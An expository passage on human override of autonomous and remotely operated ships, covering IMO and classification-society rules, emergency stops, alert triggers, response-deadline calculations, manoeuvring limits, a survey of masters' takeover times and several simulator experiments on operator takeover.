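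These are physical minimums rather than measurements. A working link is slower because equipment has to compress the video, encrypt and route the data, and resend anything lost.

At 12 knots, the container ship travels about three metres in half a second. The link's delay is short compared with the time the rudder takes to move. SOLAS allows the steering gear up to 28 seconds to move the rudder from 35 degrees on one side to 30 degrees on the other. A steady half-second delay therefore makes little difference in open water. It matters more beside a quay, where the ship may have only a few metres to spare and an operator steering by a late picture can easily overcorrect. A varying delay is worse because the operator cannot learn to allow for it.

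IMO lists latency, the delay in a network, among the factors to consider in designing the link, but sets no limit. It also says that the location of a remote control station should not affect its ability to control the ship, which is, strictly speaking, impossible. ABS requires latency to be "sufficient for the required latency of the function", which is close to circular. In practice, the designer has to propose a limit, and tests have to show that the connection stays within it. Each approved ship should therefore have a limit, but the limits may differ between ships.

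The Code's chapter on software says that people should also be able to take over "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption to ongoing operations". This could conflict with "immediately", for example if an instant switch in the middle of a turn would make the rudder jump. The best way to reconcile the two standards is probably to require that the operator can always take control at once and that the designer makes an instant transfer as smooth as possible. Letting the software delay the transfer until its own conditions were met would defeat the purpose of an override.

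### What the classification societies add

ABS published its requirements before IMO adopted the Code, and they are stricter on some points. The operator must be able to regain control from an autonomous function "at all times", and to take over whenever the operator considers it necessary, whereas the Code's wording is only "if required". ABS also requires an assessment of what would happen if the operator tried to regain control and failed, and measures to limit the damage.

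Its rule on backup power comes close to requiring a figure for how long a transfer takes. If a shore station loses mains power, its batteries must last long enough for the autonomous function to end safely and for control to pass to the operator. ABS reviews the battery calculations, and the company cannot do them without estimating the transfer time, a kind of figure that the Code leaves out.

The risk categories show how much value ABS places on having someone on board. For an autonomous function whose failure could be immediately dangerous, such as steering, ABS rates the risk as low if an operator on board supervises it continuously, medium if an operator on board supervises it periodically, and high if no operator is on board, even if someone on land supervises it continuously. For functions whose failure would become dangerous only eventually, continuous supervision from land lowers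 the rating from high to medium.

A higher risk rating brings stricter technical requirements. For instance, at medium and high risk, the network must keep critical tasks going after a single failure, and developers must test the software both in simulation and physically, while at low risk ABS accepts either test. ABS therefore relaxes some engineering requirements because it assumes that a person who is watching continuously will step in successfully. If people are worse at this than ABS assumes, a ship with a low rating may be more dangerous than one with a high rating.

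Surveyors attend the tests of a remote station both on the ship and ashore. The tests cover the transfer of control and the effects of a lost, intermittent or degraded connection. They are good evidence that the equipment works, but weaker evidence of how an operator would handle an unexpected transfer in the middle of the night, since everyone taking part presumably knows that a transfer is coming.

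Other societies approach override mainly through how they classify ships. DNV's *AROS Class Notations* distinguish ships by function, mode of operation, and whether control is on board, off the ship or both. Bureau Veritas' *Different Degrees of Control* (2024) separates the degree of automation from the degree of control, and has four degrees for the gradual transfer of control from the ship to the remote centre. In Japan, ClassNK's *Towards MASS social implementation* (2023) calls for confirmation that the override methods suit the ship's specific use. This seems right, since a design that works for a crewed coaster may be useless on a crewless survey vessel.

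On the Indian Register of Shipping's scale, according to Marine Link, a level 4 system can start an action by itself but waits a predetermined time before carrying it out so that the operator can veto it. This wait has to be longer than the link delay and the operator's reaction time combined. If the operator's screen has frozen, the wait may end before the operator knows it has begun. At level 5 the system acts without waiting, though the operator can still intervene in an emergency.

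### Emergency stops

A stop button seems a simpler alternative to this transfer. No one has to match the controls first, and a short command may get through on a link too poor for video. The button is also fairly easy to keep separate from the navigation software. Where the engine is controlled from the bridge, SOLAS regulation II-1/31 already requires an emergency stop on the bridge that is independent of the normal bridge controls.

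The button's effect depends on the design. It may cut the engine and let the ship coast. It may disconnect the software and leave the rudder and engine at their last settings, so a turning ship keeps turning until somebody takes the helm. Or it may make the software stop the ship and hold it in place. This last design gives the best result if the software works, but may achieve nothing if the software is at fault. The operator has to know in advance which of these will happen.

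Ships also need a long distance to stop. IMO's manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship up to 15 times its own length to stop with the engine full astern, which for *Genbu* is about two kilometres. In the collision example, there were 20 minutes and open water, so stopping would have let the crossing ship pass well ahead. In a narrow channel with another ship close behind, stopping could cause a collision.

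A full override lets the operator steer around a danger or use more power to get clear of it, but only if every step of the transfer has worked. It makes sense for a ship to have both a full override and a stop command, with the stop command sent by a separate path. ABS calls for tests of emergency shutdowns only "where provided", which suggests that its autonomy requirements do not always make one compulsory.

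IMO calls for a separate mechanism to cut off a remote operations centre's communications and control if an intruder compromises the centre's security. The ship should then enter a fallback state or be controlled from elsewhere, possibly its own bridge. A false alarm would also cut off a legitimate operator, so a crewless ship needs either a second centre that can take over or a fallback state that is safe wherever the ship is.

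## When should a person step in, and how much time is there?

Even a correctly executed transfer of control can come too late, depending on what triggers it, how long the operator then needs, and how long the ship can wait.

### What should prompt an intervention?

The Code's chapter on alerts comes closest to an official list of when a person should step in. IMO gives examples of events that should raise an alert: the ship enters a fallback state, needs to enter one or cannot reach one, a failure leaves it without a backup for something important, or the remote operations centre loses power. Another is that a critical system "exceeds or is about to exceed" its design domain. An alert when the system is only "about to" exceed its domain could give the operator several minutes to get ready. Suppose a lookout system needs two miles of visibility, and visibility has dropped from five miles to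 three in ten minutes. If the trend continues, the system will leave its domain in five minutes.

The chapter sets no minimum passing distance. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) describes a ship that switches between three states depending on visibility, the closest point of approach (CPA) and the time to reach it (TCPA). The collision-avoidance software activates when the predicted CPA falls below one nautical mile, and the ship moves to the third state if the risk keeps growing. The container ship's 0.7-mile pass would have crossed this threshold. A company could use the same kind of threshold to call the operator, but the distance would have to change with the waters, because every passing ship in a channel half a mile wide would set off a one-mile alarm.

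Disagreement between sensors is another reason to call someone. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) includes sensor loss and the jamming or spoofing of satellite positioning among the failures that designers can foresee. Jamming drowns out the signal and is fairly easy to detect, but spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, which may give a plausible position. The only symptom might be that the satellite receiver puts the ship in mid-channel while the radar shows the shore 300 metres closer than it should be. Software that averaged the two positions would hide the disagreement from the operator.

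A person may also need to step in when another ship breaks the rules. Under COLREG's Rule 17, a ship with the right of way keeps its course and speed at first. It may manoeuvre once the other ship is clearly failing to give way, and it must do so once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The rule gives no distances, so applying it requires judging what the other ship's crew intends to do. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, regard this as one of the main reasons to keep people involved. Software can model rocks, weather and visibility, but it can only guess what a person steering another ship will do next, and acting on that guess may be too risky.

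Some dangers do not show up in distances or sensor faults. Christensen and colleagues give the example of a flag that warns of divers in the water. A course that clears the flag's buoy by 50 metres avoids the only object on the radar but may still pass over a diver. They propose a fast monitor that compares the camera picture with scenes from earlier voyages. If the scene is unusual, the monitor triggers a slower vision-language model, an AI model that can interpret images and describe them in words. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds retained most of the understanding of slower ones. However, the evidence that the fast monitor works at sea comes from only a few examples, and the slower model never receives a hazard that the monitor misses.

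The last trigger is the operator's own doubt. On a conventional ship, STCW requires the officer of the watch to call the master if visibility drops, other ships' movements cause concern, the engines or steering break down, or the officer is in any doubt. Software can only do something similar if its designers define doubt for it, for instance as a confidence score below some limit. The operator's doubt can cover situations that nobody thought to list, but only if the operator is watching the ship at the time. It also depends on the company, because operators who have to write a report justifying every takeover will probably wait until they are sure.

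### Why not warn earlier?

Raising the alert sooner would give operators more time, but the alert would be less accurate because small errors in measuring the other ship's movement grow with distance.

Suppose the tracking software's estimate of another ship's direction of approach is wrong by three degrees. The predicted CPA is then off by about a quarter of a mile at a range of five miles, and by about half a mile at ten. If the alarm threshold is one mile, then at ten miles a ship that will really pass at 1.5 miles can set off the alarm, while a ship that will pass at half a mile may not. At the closing speed in the container ship example, ten miles gives 35 minutes of warning and five miles gives less than 18, so doubling the warning time also doubles the error.

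That calculation assumes that both ships hold their course, which becomes less likely the further ahead it predicts. A ferry that appears set to collide in 35 minutes may be due to turn into port in ten, and in that case an early alert would be a false alarm even with perfect sensors.

False alarms take up attention, and an operator who has seen many alerts resolve themselves may be slower to respond to the next one. A two-stage warning reduces this problem. A quiet notice at long range prompts the operator to watch a ship, and an alarm follows only if the danger persists. Under the Code, each situation should, if practicable, produce no more than one alert. A designer could meet this requirement by raising the priority of the first alert instead of adding a second.

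### The response deadline and the response time

However early the alert comes, the operator has to be ready before the ship runs out of time. Rødseth and colleagues turn this into a condition that a designer can check. The response deadline, T_DL, is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the ship safe in a given situation. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest the operator will need to reach the controls, gain situational awareness and be ready to act. An operator may leave the controls safely only if

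T_DL > T_MR

Both quantities are worst cases. If an operator is usually ready in 30 seconds but sometimes needs three minutes, T_MR is three minutes.

Rødseth and colleagues set the operator's deadline as the shortest one among all the ship's functions. If the navigation system could carry on safely for nine minutes but an overheating engine will stop in four, the operator has four minutes to step in.

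To find the deadline for one function, Fjørtoft and Rødseth trace each sequence of events that could end in a fallback state and add up the times of its steps. The worst case is the sequence that gets there soonest:

T_DL = the smallest total time among all paths to fallback

A crossing ship might force the container ship into fallback in eight minutes, while a fog bank ahead would do so in five. The deadline is then five minutes, even if the crossing ship looks more alarming.

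This works only if the software can calculate a time for each step. Rødseth and colleagues call automation "constrained" if the system can calculate its deadline and alert the operator at least that far ahead. With "partial" automation, the system can cope for a while but cannot calculate how long, so operators have to judge whether they can leave the desk. Fjørtoft and Rødseth would remove the uncertain cases by either giving the software a fixed time to find a solution before it must alert someone or having a person supervise from the start. The fixed time limit will produce some unnecessary alerts, since the software might have found a solution a minute later, but it gives the operator a testable deadline.

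The condition leaves out the time the order takes to reach the ship and the time the ship takes to respond, because T_MR ends when the operator is ready to act. Suppose the last safe moment to turn is 100 seconds away, the operator needs 90 seconds to get ready, and the link, rudder and hull together need another 20. The condition appears to be met, but the ship turns ten seconds too late. The designer has to subtract these delays from the deadline before checking the condition.

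### Where the time goes

The full interval between an alert and a change in the ship's movement has six parts:

1. Noticing. This takes a moment if the alert is loud and the operator is at the desk. In a takeover there may be no alert, so the time lost before anyone notices has no fixed limit.
2. Reaching the controls. A seated operator is already there, a master in a cabin has to get up and walk, and an operator who is busy with another ship has to break off first.
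3. Understanding what is happening, which covers both the traffic and what the software has been doing about it.
4. Deciding what to do. This can include a call to the master if the company's procedures demand one.
5. The link delay, for an operator ashore.
6. The ship's own response, from the first movement of the rudder until the ship has moved far enough out of the way.

Only the last two are mainly engineering matters. Both Norwegian papers give rough figures for the first four combined. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest less than 10 seconds for an operator already supervising the ship, less than 120 seconds for one at the controls but busy with something else, and less than 10 minutes for one who is elsewhere and possibly asleep. They based these figures on experience in conventional shipping. A year later, Rødseth and colleagues used about one minute for a crew member who is awake but doing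 another task, and about 20 minutes for a sleeping crew.

The allowance for a sleeping person thus doubled between two papers that share an author. The papers don't contradict each other, since neither presents its numbers as measurements, but the difference shows how much room a company would have when choosing a figure for its own ship. The 10-second figure also looks optimistic, because Christensen and colleagues cite first experiments on highly automated inland vessels that suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

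### Nine minutes or 90 seconds

Suppose two ships are 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots. They will meet in 12 minutes if neither acts. If the turn has to start when they are 1.5 miles apart, that leaves 4.5 miles, or 9 minutes. An operator doing paperwork at the desk would have time to look at the radar, check the software's planned action, call the other ship by radio and still turn in good time.

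If a vessel comes out from behind an island 1 mile away and the closing speed is 20 knots, the ships will meet in 3 minutes. If the turn is due when they are half a mile apart, the operator has 90 seconds. That may be enough for somebody who was already watching. Fjørtoft and Rødseth allow up to 120 seconds for somebody at the desk on other work, which is too long here, and a master asleep in a cabin could not respond in time.

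In both examples, the distance at which the turn must start already allows for the time the ship takes to respond, so that time should not be subtracted again. The distance depends heavily on the ship's size.

### How quickly can a large ship turn or stop?

IMO's manoeuvring standards, which set the 15-length limit on stopping, date from 2002 and apply to ships of 100 metres and longer. A flag State may allow very heavy ships up to 20 lengths to stop. The standards also set limits for turning. With the rudder at 10 degrees, a ship may travel up to 2.5 lengths before its heading changes by 10 degrees. With the rudder hard over, it may travel up to 4.5 lengths forward before it is at right angles to its old course, and the diameter of its turn may be up to 5 lengths.

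| Manoeuvre | Limit in ship lengths | 134 m ship (*Genbu*'s length) | 300 m ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10° of turn, rudder at 10° | 2.5 | 335 m | 750 m |
| Distance forward in a 90° turn, rudder hard over | 4.5 | 603 m | 1,350 m |
| Diameter of the turn, rudder hard over | 5 | 670 m | 1,500 m |
| Full-astern stop | 15 | 2.0 km | 4.5 km |

These are the worst results the standards allow, and many ships do better, but they show how much the two examples depend on the ship. In the first encounter, two ships meet head-on at 15 knots each. If one is 300 metres long and only just meets the standard, a gentle 10 degrees of rudder will change its heading by 10 degrees only after it has travelled 750 metres, which takes about 97 seconds. The ships close by 0.8 miles in that time, more than half of the 1.5 miles they had left. The operator would have to use more rudder or start earlier.

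In the second encounter, with each ship making 10 knots, the same ship would not have completed its first 10 degrees of turn before the half mile was used up. Even a ship of *Genbu*'s length could use about 0.36 miles of the 0.5. A half-mile limit therefore suits a small, agile vessel, or at least an operator who puts the rudder hard over. A large ship may have needed to start turning before the other vessel came into view. In that case, no operator could have started the turn in time, and the ship would have had to pass the island more slowly or further off.

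Stopping takes far longer. If the 300-metre ship slows at a steady rate from 15 knots and needs the full 4.5 kilometres, it takes more than 19 minutes to stop. In that time, the ship covers 2.4 miles and an oncoming ship at 15 knots covers almost 5, for a total of more than 7 miles. Stopping would have come too late even at the start of the first example, when the ships were 6 miles apart and 9 minutes were still left for a turn.

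Each possible action has its own deadline. This complicates Fjørtoft and Rødseth's method, because the fallback in their example is a full stop. If a ship relies on stopping when no operator responds, it must begin while a stop can still work, and the operator's time to respond ends at that point. The operator may therefore have to respond well before the last safe moment to turn.

### How long do captains think they need?

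When an officer calls the master to the bridge, the handover is much like taking control of an autonomous ship. The master has been resting or working elsewhere, so from their point of view the ship was operating autonomously, and they must now understand a problem and take charge. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used this similarity to estimate how long a takeover might take. Their preliminary results appeared in September 2025.

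They wrote an online questionnaire with the help of marine officers and circulated it through shipping companies and seafarers' associations, asking recipients to pass it on. Forty-seven people responded, all men with a master mariner's licence, and 37 answered every question. They asked the masters how often and why officers had called them to the bridge, and how long they needed to get there and understand the situation well enough to decide. For the most recent emergency call and the most stressful one, they also asked how long the masters took, how much time they had, and how much the officer and the bridge alarms helped.

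Thirty-eight of the 47 had received emergency calls, on average about 11 in their careers. The most common reason was a threat of collision (44 percent), followed by technical faults (25 percent), heavy traffic (21 percent) and bad weather (14 percent).

On average, the masters thought they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. Nine of the 47 masters gave 5 minutes for an emergency, and Wróbel and colleagues point out that a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 miles in that time. The estimates had almost no correlation with experience (−0.007).

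| | Most recent emergency call | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to understand the situation and take over | 3.2 min | 3.1 min |
| Average time available | 10.3 min | 8.1 min |
| Officer's handover fully effective | 32 of 37 | 27 of 37 |

The masters took about as long in the most stressful cases as in the most recent ones, although they had roughly two minutes less to spare. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters respond to every call as fast as they can and learn how urgent it is only when they reach the bridge. If so, calling a master earlier would help more than marking an alert "very urgent", which would not bring the master to the bridge much sooner.

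Masters found the alarms less effective than the officers. In the most stressful cases, 18 of 37 masters found the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment effective, 8 partly effective and 11 ineffective. A crewless ship has no officer on board to tell the remote operator that, for example, the fishing boat ahead has been behaving oddly. Remote operators may save the time it takes to walk to the bridge, but then use it to work out what an officer would have told them in one sentence.

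These figures are useful mainly because so few others exist. Forty-seven volunteers cannot represent the world's masters, as Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge, and their answers rely on memory. People are poor at timing themselves in an emergency, and few masters would want to report that they were slow. Masters whose late arrival ended in an accident may also have been less likely to take part. These problems would tend to make the estimates too short.

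It is also unclear whether the masters' answers include the time needed to reach the bridge. The question covered it, but Wróbel and colleagues later write that the answers leave it out. A seated remote operator could take less than 2.9 minutes if that time is included, while a master on board would take longer if it is not.

In any case, an average is the wrong figure for the time condition, which needs the longest response a company should plan for. Set against the two encounters, the estimates look like this:

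| Person who has to respond | Estimated time | Ready within 9 minutes? | Ready within 90 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator already supervising the ship (Fjørtoft and Rødseth) | under 10 s | Yes | Yes |
| Operator at the desk, busy with another task (Fjørtoft and Rødseth) | under 2 min | Yes | Not reliably |
| Master called in an emergency, average (Wróbel and colleagues) | 2.9 min | Yes | No |
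| Master called in an emergency, longest estimate (Wróbel and colleagues) | 10 min | No | No |
| Sleeping crew (Rødseth and colleagues) | about 20 min | No | No |

Nine minutes would not be enough for at least one master in the survey to arrive in time, although a company that planned around the average master would conclude that it is plenty.

### What counts as "ample time"?

Paragraph 8.7.4 of the Code calls for "ample time" but does not give a number of minutes or a method for calculating one. The Code also does not specify how quickly people who are "prepared to take over" should be able to do so. In terms of the time condition, IMO has asked for a long T_DL and a short T_MR without quantifying either.

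There is a fair argument for leaving the figure out, because any single number would be too strict for some ships and too lax for others. Ninety seconds may be enough for an operator watching a small survey vessel, while nine minutes may be too little for a tanker whose master is asleep. IMO also based the Code on goals so that it would not tie ships to one technology.

This is a reason not to set one figure for all ships, but each ship could still have its own. Paragraph 8.7.4 already refers to the concept of operations, and that document could state the longest response time the company expects in each mode of operation, the shortest deadline the system can guarantee, and how the company arrived at both. A flag State could ask for this now, under its general power to request further information during approval.

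"Ample" also implies a larger margin than the time condition requires. If the operator needs 179 seconds and has 180, the condition holds, but hardly anyone would call that ample. A reasonable test might be whether the operator could fail once and try again. An operator who needs three minutes and has nine could try again after a frozen screen or a misread radar echo, but one who needs a minute and has 90 seconds would not have time for a second attempt.

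If a ship fails the test, the company can extend the deadline by slowing the ship down or shorten the response by keeping someone at the controls. In the second encounter, if the ship had been making 5 knots instead of 10, the closing speed would have been 15 knots and there would have been two minutes to respond instead of 90 seconds. Rødseth and colleagues expect most ships to vary the number of people on the bridge during a voyage, with nobody there on a clear night at sea and a full bridge crew in port.

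## Can operators take over in time?

The masters in the survey estimated their own speed from memory. Several research groups have instead observed how people respond to events at a control station, usually a simulated one. Most of these experiments are small, and researchers timed the participants in only some of them. Even so, the experiments come closer than the masters' estimates to testing whether an operator can be ready before the response deadline.

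### Thirty-two people and a simulated ferry

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 people supervised autonomous vessels in a simulator. Each person intervened twice, first in a handover and then in a takeover. The researchers varied five factors, each with two settings, and randomised the combinations.

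| Factor | Settings | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Navigators or gamers | Neither group did better |
| Monitoring time before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor |
| Vessels to supervise | 1 or 3 | Worse with 3 |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse without it |

The five factors, with two settings each, make 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants, so hardly any two people can have faced identical conditions. The study therefore compares group averages, such as those of participants who had 20 seconds and those who had 60, and relies on randomisation to even out other differences between the groups.

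Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) describe what is evidently the same experiment more fully in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*. The laboratory, the number of people and most of the settings match, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

The vessel was a virtual copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. It travels at 3 knots. In the test, a 7-metre boat comes within 40 metres. The ferry detects it and slows to a stop to let it pass, but this puts the ferry on a collision course with a second boat approaching at about 5 knots. The second boat hits the ferry unless the participant presses a button for manual control and steers clear with a joystick.

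The researchers set the time available by choosing where the second boat started. At 5 knots, a boat covers about 50 metres in 20 seconds and about 150 metres in 60 seconds.

In ten sessions, the ship collided before the participant took control, and in three more it collided even though the participant had taken control. Available time had the largest effect on how well people took over, followed by task complexity and then whether the system gave a warning.

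The ten early collisions are hard to reconcile with Fjørtoft and Rødseth's figure of less than 10 seconds for an operator already supervising the ship. The participants were supervising, had orders to keep watching the screens, and knew they were in an experiment, yet in ten sessions they needed longer than the time available, which was always at least 20 seconds. Drivers of automated cars usually take over much faster, averaging 2.72 seconds across the experiments collected in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), but they are already sitting in the vehicle and facing the road.

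Cheng and colleagues also set a fairly lenient standard for a good takeover. They called its quality adequate if, when the participant took control, both boats were further from the ferry than the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres. A boat at 5 knots covers that distance in about six seconds, so an "adequate" takeover could leave the participant only that long to get out of the way.

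### One ferry against three

Performance was worse when people supervised three ferries. To put a number on this, Cheng and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. They took the probabilities from the experiment by simple counting. If *N* sessions shared a set of conditions and the participant took over in time in *n* of them, then

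P(timely takeover) = n / N

With three ferries, the model gives a probability of 0.31 that the operator fails to take over before the collision. It also gives 0.15 for a failure in the steering that follows.

However, participants with three ferries also had more traffic to monitor, with fifteen other boats compared with fewer than ten for participants with one ferry. They also had to switch the main view between ferries and work out which one was in trouble. Some of the difference may come from the busier canal, but the experiment cannot show how much. The 0.31 is best read as the result for monitoring several ferries in heavy traffic, and dividing it to get a risk per extra ship would be a mistake.

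The probabilities are also based on few observations. Three factors, each with two settings, significantly affected how long people took to take control, which makes eight combinations. If the model used two sessions from each of the 32 participants, each combination had about eight sessions on average. One unusually slow participant could then change a probability by more than ten percentage points.

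The significance tests have a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues compared five factors with five measures of performance and accepted a link whenever the p-value was below 0.05. With 25 tests, one or two links would be expected by chance even if no factor affected performance. The main link, between available time and performance, is very plausible on other grounds, so this is a reason to doubt only the weaker links.

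### Gamers, boredom and warnings

The gamers did as well as the 16 navigators, who all held valid licences, including 11 of the highest class, which has no limit on ship size. But this is weak evidence that a company could hire cheaper operators instead. With 16 people in each group, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about one standard deviation. The task also left out much of what a navigator knows. It involved a joystick, a canal and small boats, and the participants did not have to work out what the crew of a distant tanker intended.

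People were more bored after half an hour of monitoring than after five minutes, but they performed only slightly worse. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, boredom mattered only in combination with the time available, presumably because a slow start does more harm when people have 20 seconds than when they have 60.

Cheng and colleagues include a pre-warning among their factors, but not decision support. The pre-warning was a takeover request that appeared on the screen in only some sessions, in effect making those sessions handovers rather than takeovers. The request had a significant effect on how long people took.

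Practice may have affected this comparison. Veitch and colleagues report that the handover came first, so participants had already practised once before the unannounced takeover. This would make takeovers look easier than they are, and the benefit of a warning could be larger than measured. However, Cheng and colleagues describe the session order as randomised, so it is unclear how much practice contributed.

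The experiment also excluded two basic kinds of failure. From an analysis of the task, Cheng and colleagues derived seven things that an operator might fail to do:

1. Keep watching the screens.
2. Detect the danger.
3. Notice the alarm.
4. Press the button in time.
5. Judge the risk of collision.
6. Choose a way out.
7. Steer properly.

They measured five of these. They assumed nobody would fail at the first or third, because they had told participants to keep watching and had made sure participants could see and hear the request. On a real night watch, an operator could easily fail at both.

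### Knowing when to leave the software alone

Taking over quickly is only useful if the software is wrong. Researchers in Norway used a full bridge simulator to test whether seven second-year deck officers could tell when it was. The simulated ship was an 80-metre container feeder in Storfjorden, a fjord three to four nautical miles wide in the test area. The researchers took eight traffic situations from records of 1,010 real ferry crossings.

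In each situation, the officer received a notification, walked onto the bridge and found the system's proposed manoeuvre drawn on a chart next to the original route. The ship would begin the manoeuvre one to two minutes after the notification. The officer had to intervene if necessary and otherwise let the manoeuvre proceed. Some proposals were good, and others were poor or dangerous. The researchers had written them in advance instead of using real navigation software, and three independent experts had judged which ones required an intervention.

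The seven officers each went through all eight situations, for 56 runs in total. They missed needed interventions, or made them too late, as often as they intervened needlessly. They intervened correctly as often as they correctly held back. Half the situations therefore called for an intervention.

The seven officers differed widely in how often they intervened. One intervened in seven of the eight situations, catching all four bad proposals but also overriding three good ones. Another intervened only twice and so missed at least two of the bad proposals. In one situation, all seven officers correctly intervened. In another, five intervened although the experts saw no need.

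Based on these figures, the officers judged at most 42 of the 56 runs correctly, or 75 percent. At least seven interventions were needless, five in one situation and at least two more by the officer who nearly always intervened. There were therefore at least seven missed or late interventions as well.

The situation in which officers intervened needlessly five times included a ferry that had the right of way over a larger cruise ship but gave way to it anyway. In two of the five runs, the officer's manoeuvre brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel. When interviewed afterwards, the officers were unaware of this and thought they had understood the situation well. Judged by response time alone, both interventions would have counted as prompt takeovers.

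Other needless interventions were less worrying. Several officers said they intervened because they wanted to manoeuvre as early as possible. They were impatient with the system's timing, but acting early is often good seamanship when giving way. The fastest intervention came after only 15 seconds, so some officers chose to take less than one to two minutes, though they did not necessarily use that time well.

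The officers' accuracy had no clear relation to how well they said they understood the system's reasoning. Seven officers are too few to settle the question, but the result still means a company should not take an operator's confidence as proof of competence.

Half the situations in this experiment needed an intervention, far too many for a real navigation system. Suppose the software was wrong only once in 100 manoeuvres, and operators still judged 75 percent of both good and bad proposals correctly, the best rate consistent with these results. In 400 manoeuvres, they would catch three of the four bad ones and interrupt 99 of the 396 good ones. Operators would probably intervene less as they learned that the software was usually right, but they might then also miss more of its rare mistakes.

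### Acting first or understanding first

An officer on board may have no warning before the software gives up control. In *Features of the time required by navigator to respond to emergency collision*, Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025) simulated this by hiding the display behind a whiteboard until the scenario began. Students, officers and captains then had to avoid another vessel without having seen the traffic develop.

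Among those who avoided a collision, the students and officers responded relatively quickly. They judged that they had too little time to understand the situation, so they acted to gain time and distance. The captains responded later, once they had gathered enough information.

This makes response time harder to use as a measure of readiness, because the maximum response time includes gaining situational awareness. A student who slows the ship after a few seconds has acted, but may still not know where the other vessel is going. If a company timed only the first action, its least experienced people could appear to be the most ready. Slowing down first may still be sensible when it keeps the ship safe long enough to find out more.

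The comparison covers only people who succeeded, so it does not prove that either approach is safe. Some of those who collided may have acted just as fast or waited just as carefully. The whiteboard also makes the task harder than ordinary supervision, in which the operator has had a chance to follow the traffic. The task is closer to that of a master called from a cabin, or a remote operator who has been busy with another ship.

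### Missed alarms in a shore control centre

Several people may have to respond one after another, which an experiment with a single operator cannot test. The European project MUNIN built a prototype control centre for uncrewed bulk carriers on ocean voyages. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's trials, in which four master mariners and a ship's engineer took turns as operator, captain and engineer.

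The operator watched six ships, each with a dashboard of nine panels. Each panel showed a green, yellow or red flag, so the operator had 54 flags to watch. An operator who could not solve a problem was supposed to ask a supervisor, who would bring in the captain or the engineer. A member of the project played the supervisor.

The participants went through five scenarios in two days. Two involved engine faults, and one involved another ship that broke the collision regulations. In the fourth, the weather worsened and the rerouting software failed. In the fifth, the operator and captain had to steer through a channel to an anchorage and transfer control to a crew that came aboard.

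Both kinds of failure that Cheng and colleagues had excluded occurred in this study. One operator missed an alarm while handling several tasks at once, and participants said they would probably have missed others without a sound. Some alarms came late because the thresholds were badly set, and the system sometimes failed to raise an alarm at all.

In the collision scenario, the operator received a red flag and tried to deal with it alone. "I called the captain late", he said afterwards. The centre had no rule about when an operator must ask for help. When the captain arrived, he knew nothing about the situation and had to rely on the operator and the shared screens to understand it.

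The team therefore lost time twice, first while the operator investigated and then while the captain caught up. Suppose an operator spends two minutes on a problem before calling, and the captain then needs the 2.9 minutes that masters gave on average for an emergency. The captain, who has the final say, will not be ready until nearly five minutes have passed. A company that times the operator and the captain separately, and plans around the slower of the two, will underestimate its response time.

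These trials are good evidence of how a control room can fail, but not of how often. Each scenario ran once, with one operator and one captain. The participants had about two hours to get used to the concept and the equipment. Some of the software was unfinished, and technical faults affected what the participants did. Man and colleagues did not report how long anyone took to take control.

A later experiment, in *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, based its remote control station on a complete ship's bridge system. Six people supervised simulated cargo ships while researchers assessed the operators' performance and sense of the situation. Although the components were supposed to be reliable, problems remained, including limits on what the operators could perceive. The difficulties in MUNIN were therefore probably not all due to an unfinished prototype.

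### What does the operator know when control passes?

An operator can press the right button in time and still misunderstand the traffic, as two of the officers in Storfjorden did. Researchers often test operators' understanding with the situation awareness global assessment technique, or SAGAT. They stop a simulation at random moments, ask questions such as where the nearest ship is and where it is heading, and compare the answers with what was happening in the simulator.

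At Japan's National Maritime Research Institute, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues adapted this method for remote operation in *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*. They stopped the simulator at points chosen in advance and asked operators what information they had used and what they planned to do. They also tracked the operators' eye movements.

The simulated ship was *Shinpo*, a 16.5-metre experimental vessel that steered itself between waypoints. During the voyage, the screen showing the view ahead failed. The operator had to take over, steer towards the next waypoint, and return the ship to automatic navigation once the screen was working and the ship was back on its route. A second system failure later ended the test.

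The table shows how the three participants divided their attention between the displays, giving the share for the first part of the test and then for the second.

| Participant | View ahead | Chart | Ship's speed, heading and rudder | Control panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30%, then 26% | 34%, then 52% | 32%, then 22% | 4%, then 0% |
| 2 | 92%, then 79% | 3%, then 12% | 3%, then 8% | 2%, then 1% |
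| 3 | 72%, then 73% | 15%, then 22% | 13%, then 5% | 0%, then 0% |

Two of the three relied mainly on the view ahead, the display that failed. One of them had a professional officer's licence and had used the simulator hundreds of times, so inexperience alone does not explain the preference. After the first failure, all three looked at the chart more. They may have learned to keep track of the ship's position in case they lost the view again.

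A person who has just been through one failure may prepare for the next, so a second handover test may measure someone more alert than an ordinary operator.

In the interviews, the participants said that before a breakdown they would need to know their own ship's position, speed and rudder angle, where other ships were and how they were moving, and where there was shallow or empty water. They said they would centre the rudder and stop if the view ahead did not come back. Some of this information was hard to get at the station because the chart was some distance from the operator's seat and no screen showed what was behind the ship.

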